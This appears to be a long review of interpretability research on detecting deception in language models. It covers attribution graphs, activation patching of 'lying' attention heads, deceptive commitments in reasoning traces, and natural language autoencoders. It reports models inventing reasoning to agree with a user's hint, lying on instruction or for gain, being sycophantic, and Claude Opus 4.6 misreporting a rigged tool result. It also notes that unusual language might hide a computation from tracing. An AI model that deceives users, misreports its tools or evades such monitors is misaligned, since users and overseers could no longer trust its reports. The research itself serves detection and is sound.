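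When the hint was 3, Haiku gave the correct final answer to the cosine problem, but it reached that answer by inventing an incorrect value of 0.6 for the cosine. A test that scored only final answers would have marked the reply correct.

### What the trace adds

Someone who reads only the hinted reply sees a cosine, a correct multiplication and a result, in a sensible order. The lack of working for the cosine might make a careful reader suspicious, but Haiku also showed no working for the square root, which it did compute.

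Changing the hint exposes the difference without any access to the model's internals. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a follow-up to earlier tests of this kind, inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a mention of the answer a Stanford professor had indicated. It found that Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Such a test can show that a hint affects the answer, but the researcher has to guess in advance which part of the prompt to vary. A graph traces backwards from the answer, so it could reveal an influence nobody had thought of. It also shows the intermediate steps, here the division by 5, which explains why a hint of 2 produces exactly 0.4.

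A probe for falsehood would be unsuited to this case, because Haiku probably encodes no value for this cosine that could contradict 0.8, and 0.8 is nearly correct. The response misleads the user by implying that Haiku derived the number independently and thereby confirmed the result. A probe for dishonest intent might respond to that, but it would not identify which step was invented.

The trace also does not establish strategic deception, since Haiku may have learned in training to confirm people's answers by reflex. Distinguishing the two would require knowing why Haiku used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattery or to the use of hints played a role, but their graph could not show any because the choice to draw on the hint was part of the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

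### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues drew their published examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight. They had not extended the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. The method also works poorly when an answer depends on reasoning spread over several paragraphs, because each graph explains only one token.

Frozen attention causes many of the failures. When Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier word "Sally", but that doesn't explain how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting question. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how Haiku determined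 that B was right.

Error nodes can hide even more. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in which the letters were scrambled and oddly capitalised. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had learned its features from ordinary text and had few that fitted this prompt. Someone could presumably hide a computation from this method by using unusual language.

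A graph also shows only active features, even when the answer depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If Haiku recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer. To explain the made-up answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them unless someone adds them. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

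In other cases the graph describes the stand-in correctly but the real model works differently. According to the graphs, activating features for unknown names should have made Haiku decline to answer the question about Jordan, but in the real model it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues say failures like this were uncommon in their case studies. In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they changed activations in both the stand-in and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later but became very different over many layers, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than short ones.

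People can also mislabel features. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought that a feature stood for any sum ending in 5, when it actually stood for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could run every possible sum of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test every relevant input for the dozens of slightly different features that relate to refusing a request, or for those that might relate to lying.

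Unlike an auditor, Lindsey and colleagues also had the advantage of a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine example, because they had designed the prompt to elicit agreement with the user. They call the example somewhat artificial and acknowledge that it does not simulate an audit without strong prior suspicions.

### What a clean trace is worth

The same paper also applied the method to a model that had been given a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic that tracing could eventually help audit models for deception, but they caution against exaggerating how ready it is. They write that the present method might catch a problem by luck but would very probably miss the computation that matters. If they traced a model and found nothing wrong, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

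A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous flaw, and that tracing finds the flaw in a quarter of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a model has the flaw after a clean trace is

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

so the audit has lowered the risk only from 10% to 7.7%. A positive finding is worth much more, provided that interventions on the real model confirm it.

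### Tracing attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem of frozen attention. An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by computing a score from the activations at both. If x is the activation at the position that receives information, z is the activation at the position that might supply it, and W is the head's table of weights, then

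score = xᵀ W z

Both activations are approximately sums of features. Multiplying out the sums turns the score into a list of contributions, one for each pair of features:

contribution of features i and j = a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j)

a_i and b_j are the strengths of the two features, and u_i and v_j are their directions. Error terms again cover what the features leave out. The method also records which heads carried each arrow in the graph, so a researcher can look up why those heads drew on a particular word.

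This explained why the attention heads carried "B" to the output in the multiple-choice example. "Correct answer" features were active on the text of option B, and the heads responded to them. Kamath and colleagues could shift Haiku's choice by suppressing those features on B and activating them on another option. It remained partly unclear how Haiku had worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the earlier steps.

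In another of their examples, Haiku was asked to say yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku did not clearly recall the right colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. A model may therefore be able to recognise a false statement without encoding the true alternative, in which case a researcher who tried to detect a lie by searching its activations for that alternative would not find it.

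However, this version uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so influence through the MLPs is no longer a simple product and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also has no automatic way to show why a head did not attend to the other available words. Kamath and colleagues did not include the hinted cosine problem in their case studies, so why Haiku used the hint is still unexplained.

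### Open tools and cheaper labels

At first only Anthropic could trace its models in this way. In May 2025 the company released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models, along with a website for exploring them (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. It needs suitable transcoders for the model, and these take a lot of compute to train. Outsiders can't use it to repeat the cosine experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic has not published the model's weights.

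Lindsey and colleagues report that interpreting a single graph can take one of their researchers over an hour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the time as a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each word could have its own graph.

In 2026, Patel, Zhang and Hu, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for most of the labelling. It writes a description of each feature from texts that activate the feature, sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features to them, and then cleans up the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

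They tested the method with Google's Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of the graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group of features for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. Two others contained the right features, but GPT-5 mini failed to group them, and one had no such features. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

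Patel and colleagues also searched without a hypothesis, which is closer to what an auditor has to do. They labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another language model rate how interesting each graph was, and read the top ten themselves. They found something worth reporting in two of them. In one, features for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, apparently because the model was about to name a fork of a river.

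The labels were too coarse for arithmetic and missed structure that researchers already knew about. This is a serious weakness for cases like the hinted cosine, where the interpretation depends on distinguishing a "divide by 5" feature from a general feature for numbers. The pipeline also ignores the arrows between features when it groups them, although a human reader uses them to work out what a feature does.

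### Recognising unfaithful reasoning automatically

Lindsey and colleagues wondered whether a classifier could learn to detect unfaithful reasoning from patterns in the graphs, without anyone having to read each one. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports such patterns for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, while graphs for unfaithful answers were more fragmented. The study proposes a neural network that predicts from a graph's structure whether an answer is faithful.

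Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, turned tracing into a detector for longer written reasoning. Tracing every token would take too much computation, so they pick a few in each sentence, looking for places where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed. They draw a small graph for each sentence and compress it into a list of numbers, then make a second list by averaging the model's activations over the sentence's tokens. They then connect the sentences to make two maps of the whole chain of reasoning, one from the traces and one from the activations. The further apart the maps are, the more likely the detector is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

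This combines the two strategies, and Shen and colleagues report better results than existing detectors on four datasets. But an auditor can't tell from a large distance between the maps what the model did instead of the reasoning it wrote, as they could from the division by 5 in Haiku. The labels are also weaker than those in the cosine experiment, because they rest on observable signs of unfaithful reasoning and nobody intervened on the model to confirm each one. If a chain of reasoning looks sound but the model worked backwards from a hint, it could be labeled faithful, and the detector's correct alarm would be scored as a mistake.

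## Tracing lies in open-weight models

Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they could not show why Haiku drew on the user's hint. Researchers who study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often start with attention. They change the output of individual attention heads and check whether the model then tells the truth instead of lying. This test doesn't require labeling features, and they can repeat it on new lies to see whether the same heads matter.

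### Copying one head's output

In activation patching, researchers run a model twice and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. Suppose they ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, first telling it to be honest and then telling it to lie. Let s be its raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False". If s is 4 in the honest run and −3 in the lying run, the model answers "True" the first time and "False" the second.

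One attention head outputs (1, 2) in the honest run and (−2, 2) in the lying run. The researchers repeat the lying run, replace this head's output with (1, 2) and let the later layers compute as usual. If s rises to 1, the model now answers "True", and the patch has closed this share of the gap:

(s patched − s lying) / (s honest − s lying) = (1 + 3) / (4 + 3) ≈ 57%

If copying another head's output only moves s from −3 to −2.9, that head has little effect by itself. The first head's output from the honest run is enough to change the answer, but the patch doesn't show what that output represents. It could be the truth of the statement, the instruction to lie, or just the word "True".

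### Lies on instruction

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) used this method on Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They told the model to lie about easy true-or-false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. At first it tended to answer "False" whatever the statement. It lied consistently only when they also wrote the opening words of its reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one!" With the best prompts it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, which is possible only if it can tell which answer is correct.

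Probes trained to recognise true statements in the honest runs often worked in the lying runs too, but only up to about layer 23 of 80. In later layers, many were wrong up to 90% of the time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the estimate.

Copying all attention output in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. The researchers then used 50 science statements and one lying prompt to narrow the search to 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total. Copying the output of only these heads worked better, perhaps because other heads in the same layers have the opposite effect. The table gives the accuracy in each condition to show how well the effect of the 46 heads generalized.

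| Instruction to lie | Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with 46 heads copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one used to choose the heads | Science | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| The same | Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | Chemical elements | 89.2% | 19.4% | 91.4% |
| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 29.5% |

The patched model did slightly better than the honest one in the third row, but still did worse than guessing in the second and fourth.

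In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and traced how it produced its answer. They used the model's final output step to convert its intermediate activations into word predictions, which shows what word it would produce if it stopped at that layer. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra". A few tokens later, their predictions shifted between wrong cities, including Sydney and Perth, before settling on "Melbourne". These shifts occurred on template tokens, the fixed markers that separate a user's question from the model's reply.

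By setting the output of different components to zero, Huan and colleagues identified these stages:

1. MLPs in layers 1 to 15 begin to build the lie on the template tokens.
2. Around layer 10, the template tokens draw on the subject of the question, here "Australia". One or two layers later they draw on the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token before the reply collects the result, and later layers refine the answer.

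Blocking these steps often made the model tell the truth. The same components on the template tokens mattered much less when the model answered honestly. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar sequence in somewhat later layers.

They then searched for the heads that contributed most to lying, adding one at a time to the set they silenced. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered its rate of false answers to its error rate when it isn't lying. The only evidence that this also works for longer answers is one example. When told to invent a biography of Jeff Bezos, the model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads silenced it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. They also made a simulated salesperson more honest by adding a direction to the model's activations, but that experiment doesn't test the heads.

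### What else the same machinery does

An attention head that carries the word "lie" from the instruction to the reply might carry any other instruction in the same way. Two later studies suggest that at least some of the components involved in lying are also used for other tasks.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined the reversal that Campbell and colleagues had noticed. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, then perpendicular, and almost opposite by the later layers. Copying the activations of a few middle-layer attention heads from the lying runs into the honest runs reproduced most of the false answers and most of the rotation between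 the directions.

The rotation also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view, which involves no falsehood. Yang and colleagues infer that the rotation may be a general way of transforming what the model knows to suit a task. A monitor that looked for it would then flag honest answers too. But they also found the rotation without any instruction to lie, when the model played a salesperson with a reason to overstate a product's quality.

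*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the attention heads most involved in judging false statements with those most involved in sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). In twelve open models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Heads involved in instructed lying also overlapped with them in the seven models tested. In Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy shared 13 of 15 heads with a comparison task that required judging correctness, and 5 when the task did not require this judgement.

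However, silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate at which the model agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain facts barely changed. These heads evidently help the model resist falsehoods, unlike the heads that Huan and colleagues silenced, which help it lie. Heads can therefore take part in several kinds of dishonesty without causing any of them. Pandey uses "lying" only for a signal that separates true from false assertions and makes no claim about intent.

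### The sentence that commits a model to deceiving

In most of these experiments, researchers tell the model to lie. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) instead built five settings in which a model has something to gain from deception. They looked for the moment in its written reasoning when it decides to deceive.

| Setting | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Card game | Announcing a rank that does not match the cards played face down |
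| Maze | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest route, when the guide earns more the longer the explorer takes |
| Investment advice | Recommending the product that pays the adviser most and is worst for the client |
| Used-car sale | Concealing or playing down a known defect |
| Job negotiation | Claiming a better rival offer than the candidate really has |

The program that runs each setting knows the cards, the maze and the defects, so it can label every action without a human judge. To find the moment of commitment, Merrill and Srivastava cut the reasoning after sentence k and had the model continue from there 50 times:

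deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

jump at sentence k = rate after k − rate after k − 1

If 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 of 50 are deceptive after it, the deception rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Any rise above 0.3 is called a deceptive commitment. Sampling error in the difference between two such rates is at most about 0.1, so a rise above 0.3 is unlikely to be noise. In one card game, the model compared tactics in its reasoning until a sentence that began "Putting it all together", after which most continuations were deceptive.

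They collected 100,000 reasoning traces from four open reasoning models, half honest and half deceptive, and estimated the rate at each of about 1.46 million points. To save computation, they searched for the places where the rate changed most and skipped long stretches where it was flat. The share of deceptive traces with a clear commitment ranged from 58.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 16.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The later results therefore provide little evidence about deception that develops gradually or is likely from the start.

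To check the commitments, the researchers hired five online workers for each example. In one task, workers predicted the model's action from a snippet of its reasoning. All 100 examples ended in deception. The majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the snippet stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 78.7% when it included that sentence. In the other task, workers marked the first sentence that made the decision clear. They saw no clear decision in 34.2% of responses, but when a majority chose a sentence, it was the computed one 96.8% of the time. These checks support the timing of the commitments, but they don't test whether the action should be called deceptive, which is determined by the rules of each setting.

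### Which signs of commitment carry over

Merrill and Srivastava next trained classifiers to recognise commitment sentences in four of the settings and tested them on the fifth. One kind of classifier saw only how often words and word pairs occurred. Another received the activation at the last token of the sentence, from the model's final layer. A third received statistics about attention, such as

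grounding = a / (a + b)

where a is the average attention that the last token gives to each token of the current sentence, and b is the average it gives to each token of some earlier stretch of text. If a is 0.03 and b is 0.01, grounding is 0.75. The most useful statistics measured how far such values had moved from their earlier highs and lows. These are the AUROCs for deceptive commitments, averaged over the five held-out settings.

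| Model | Words in the sentence | Activations | Attention | Attention and compressed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
| Llama 8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |

Word counts barely beat guessing, because the words that mark a decision in a card game don't help identify one in a car sale. The text does contain the information, since the hired workers recognised commitments in all four models' reasoning from the text alone. A language model reading the same sentences would therefore have been a much stronger baseline.

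Attention also scored only slightly higher than activations, averaging about 0.69 compared with 0.68. Activations might have scored higher if the classifiers had not used only the final layer, since the successful probes on Llama used much earlier ones. None of the scores is high enough for an alarm that has to pick out a few sentences among many.

The attention statistics might also detect decisions in general. Merrill and Srivastava found that they predict sudden commitments to *honesty* about as well, with AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.711. A model may attend differently whenever it stops deliberating and decides.

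### The same heads in four other settings

The patching experiment tests the cause of the deception more directly. For each commitment, Merrill and Srivastava paired the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation from the same point. They copied the output of selected heads from the honest continuation into the deceptive one and measured how much this lowered the deceptive sentence's probability. They ranked the heads on the card game, kept the smallest set that halved the typical probability of each token in the sentence, and then used the same set in the other four settings.

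The sets ranged from 8 heads in the Llama model (0.8% of all its heads) to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). On new card games, they lowered the typical token probability by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model, and in the other settings by 30.7% to 77.3%. Random sets of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

Campbell and colleagues varied only the topic and wording of one task, and Huan and colleagues showed one example of a longer lie. Here, in four models, intervening on the same heads affected several kinds of deception that the researchers had not used to choose those heads. Of the experiments described so far, this one gives the best reason to think that mechanisms of deception may generalize.

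However, the drop was in the probability of one particular sentence. If the probability of each token halves, a 15-token sentence becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times less likely, but the model could still express the same plan in other words. The honest continuation is also worded differently, so copying activity from it could make the original sentence less likely just by favouring other words. As a control, Merrill and Srivastava copied activity from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, which had a weaker effect in every model. A different deceptive sentence from the same starting point would have been a closer comparison, because it would have matched the situation and changed only the wording.

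The researchers tested actual behaviour in one model, Qwen 7B. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive activity to the heads chosen on the card game while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. The share of deceptive continuations fell in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. A longer intervention might do more, since the model could resume deceiving once this one ended. The test used only ten starting points per setting, but it is direct evidence that the heads influence the model's behaviour.

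The settings differ on the surface. A false claim about cards shares little vocabulary with silence about an oil leak, and bad investment advice need not contain a false statement. The prompts are more similar in structure. Each one gives the model a role with private information and a goal that deception can serve, then has the model choose from a fixed set of actions.

Nobody instructed the models to lie, but some prompts came close. The car seller has to choose between actions called "DISCLOSE_ISSUE" and "CONCEAL_ISSUE", and one of the job candidate's three options is to reject the offer and claim a higher one. The maze guide's stated goal is to keep the explorer in the maze longer, which is hard to do without giving bad directions. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that the maze labels also don't distinguish poor navigation from deception. The heads may therefore carry over because they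 help the model choose the selfish option from a menu. It is still unknown whether they matter when a model comes up with a deception that no prompt suggested.

### Descriptions of intent and descriptions of algorithms

Even if some attention heads mattered for every known lie, it would still be unclear what justifies calling them deceptive. Strategic deception is defined by a model's beliefs and intentions, while a circuit (a set of components that together perform some function) is part of an algorithm. Some interpretability researchers argue that we must work out how descriptions of beliefs and intentions relate to descriptions of algorithms before we can build a reliable detector of strategic deception from circuits.

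Some of a model's states correspond to something simple in its activations. For example, a single direction can control whether the model refuses a request, so reading that direction shows whether it has "decided" to refuse. Other states may have no such counterpart. A chess program that searches possible continuations can be said to know that one move is better than another, but no single part of the program contains this knowledge, because it comes from the whole search. Looking for a deception circuit could be the same kind of mistake that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle saw in how people think about the mind. He compared it to touring a university's colleges and libraries and then asking where the university is.

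Critics of the argument reply that its standard is too high for such an early stage of research. Researchers have already found useful internal counterparts of some mental states without a general theory. Even a messy mechanism must be somewhere in the network, and narrowing it down to half of the model would be progress. Researchers could also aim only to detect plain lies, by comparing what the model encodes about a fact with its output.

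This last proposal is the most practical, but it works best for simple facts such as the capital of Australia. It is much less clear what to look up when a model says that a safeguard is adequate or that it found no security flaws in a program. The comparison would also miss a model that says whatever it expects people to want to hear without encoding whether it is true, as Haiku apparently did with the cosine. The argument doesn't rule out every detector, since a probe trained on examples of bad behaviour can be useful without any theory of intent. Researchers could divide strategic deception into abilities that are easier to study, such as modelling what a user believes or pursuing a goal over a long period, and look for the mechanism behind each.

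### Four ways to misread a deceptive output

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four errors that lead from a deceptive-looking output to an unjustified claim about its cause, and tests for them in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Deferred commitment is the error of treating a later report as proof of an earlier decision. Shkolnikov told the models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. No secret choice can have existed, because every run had the same text up to that question and so the same internal state. When the prompt assigned a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. Similar caution applies to the traces from the five settings. If a sentence raises the deception rate from 0.2 to 0.7, the random draw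 that produced it may have caused the decision rather than revealed an existing one.

In selection misattribution, researchers assume that the answer a model gave was the one it considered most probable. In one example, a model was given an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. A model can assign "Yes" a much higher probability and still answer "No", because it picks its words partly at random. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false. Merrill and Srivastava largely avoid this error by measuring what share of 50 continuations are deceptive.

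A model may also prefer a falsehood for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, and overlooking this is utility misattribution. In the insider-trading scenario, denying a real trade protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. A model that favours both falsehoods equally is probably just inaccurate. To test whether misleading the manager matters, Shkolnikov varied what she already knew. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know about the tip. This effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones. Even so, what the listener knows can influence whether these models conceal something, which is closer to strategic deception than a fixed reflex would be.

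The last error, emergence misattribution, is to mistake where a strategy came from. Someone who reads out another person's misleading script deceives the audience but did not devise the deception. Shkolnikov gave the trading bot either a goal and a reason to hide the tip, or these plus an explicit tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The goal and reason alone therefore did not have the same effect as also supplying the tactic, though the models may be able to work out such strategies in other cases.

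A model can have a real mechanism that favours misleading people and still be serving a goal that someone else supplied. Merrill and Srivastava put the goal in the prompt in all five of their settings, so the heads they found could belong to a mechanism that pursues whatever goal the assigned role has. Even then, the mechanism may not follow that goal closely. In an exploratory test, telling the trading bot to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money.

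Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown that a model's deception came from an objective of its own. That standard may be impossible to meet, since everything a model does can be traced to its training, its input and chance. A goal instilled by training would be just as dangerous if it persisted across conversations, whether or not it counted as the model's own. Engineers can at least test for that persistence by removing the goal from the prompt. If the deception stops, they can fix the prompt; otherwise, they have to look for its source in the model.

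## A misreported tool result in Claude Opus 4.6, examined both ways

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had meant to deceive a user when it said that a program had returned 491. The program had returned 492. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at the company studied this answer by translating the model's activations into English and by drawing an attribution graph. The translation mentioned deception, but the graph suggested an innocent cause.

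### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a readout, a few short paragraphs about what the activation encodes. The reconstructor sees only the readout and tries to rebuild the activation from it. If h is the original activation, z is the readout and ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

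loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. In an invented example with two entries, h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To judge whether an error of this size is small, they compare it with how much activations vary in general:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

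Here h̄ is the average activation. If the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.32 and the loss is 0.08, the fraction is 0.75. A reconstructor that ignored the readout and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for Anthropic's models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write readouts that lead to a small error, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from how it first wrote.

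An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start based on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this step alone, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance. Without it, some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

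Those runs show that the loss doesn't reward readable English, and it doesn't reward truth either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Zhang and Turner (2026) showed something close to this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where they warm-started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. A readout's plausibility therefore depends heavily on the summaries used for the warm start, which are one model's guesses about another.

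### The tool that returned 492

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output when that output was wrong or surprising. In the case Anthropic examined most closely, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

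Because 491 is the right answer, checking the arithmetic would not reveal the falsehood, which is about where the number came from. The user would believe that the code had produced it and could not look at the output to check.

Anthropic first described the case in the system card for Opus 4.6, its safety report on the model. Sparse autoencoder features related to bugs and deception had been active in the transcript, which led the researchers to ask whether the model meant to deceive. The readouts also referred to deception. One, on the token after "491", described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such references only at the misreported answer, not in the tokens leading up to it.

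The attribution graph showed two competing routes to the number in the reply. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the user's question, before the model called the tool. Opus 4.6 had worked out its own answer while reading the question, and its reply drew more strongly on that answer than on the tool's.

The researchers also had the model write the user's next message. It produced questions like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This suggests that the model had represented the report as doubtful, though a user might also ask this about a correct result.

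### Why Anthropic did not call it a plan

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the timing that the model registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. If an intention to mislead had led the model to write 491, signs of that intention should have appeared before the number. Instead, they appeared once the number was written and the model could compare it with the tool's result.

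The graph supports this less strongly than it first seems to. It is good evidence of where the digits came from, but a model deliberately hiding the tool's error would also have needed the number 491, and would probably have taken it from the same earlier calculation. The evidence against a plan to deceive is the absence of any sign of deception on the way to the answer, and both methods can miss such signs. An attribution graph leaves out whatever its features do not capture, and the verbalizer reads one activation from one layer. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, yet the readouts from neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion.

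Neither published account includes an intervention, which would have made the case stronger. Researchers could suppress the "ends in 91" features on the question and see whether the model then reports 492. They could also suppress the deception features throughout the transcript. If the model still wrote 491, those features would probably not be the cause of the answer.

The timing argument also applies only to the model's choice of 491. Once the model had registered the mismatch, it could have added that the tool had returned something else, but it didn't, and the graph doesn't explain this omission. One test would be to tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If it then disclosed the conflict much more often, the omission would depend on what the user could find out, which would look more like concealment.

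Despite these gaps, the two methods together gave a better account than either alone. An auditor with only the features and readouts might have concluded that Opus 4.6 lied on purpose. The graph alone would have shown that the model preferred its own arithmetic, but not that it went on to represent the result as misleading. Anthropic's diagnosis also affects how to fix the problem, since a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic needs different training from one that hides errors.

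Readouts may be especially poor at showing causes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two open models survey questions with and without some pressure towards one answer, such as a stated opinion, then trained a simple classifier on the words in the readouts. The classifier could identify the direction of the pressure (AUROC 0.814) and the model's answer (0.992), but it was little better than chance at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.601). A linear probe on the same activations detected this better, so the activations contained the information, and the readouts either left it out or expressed it in ways that a word count misses.

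Sood also extended some readouts with a sentence that correctly stated whether the pressure had worked. This helped the reconstructor no more than a sentence stating the opposite. If that holds generally, training does not reward the verbalizer for reporting whether an influence made a difference, and a better prompt would not help.

### How often the readouts are wrong

Readouts also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. When Opus 4.6 read a line of verse about a man grabbing a carrot, the readout correctly predicted a rhyme with "rabbit". But it also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

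To find out which claims were reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split readouts into separate claims and check each against the text the model had been reading. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the readouts of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

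They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much for this test to verify any single claim.

The evidence of deception in the misreported result is mixed under these rules. Deception is a theme rather than a detail, but it appeared only around the answer. The supporting evidence from the features and the invented user messages therefore matters more.

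Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the readouts' claims. Yet a language model given only the readout picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The readouts evidently carry a lot of information about the activation, often in sentences that are not true of the text. Some unsupported claims may still accurately describe what the model expected to come next, so the 76% to 93% range does not directly measure how often readouts misdescribe the activation.

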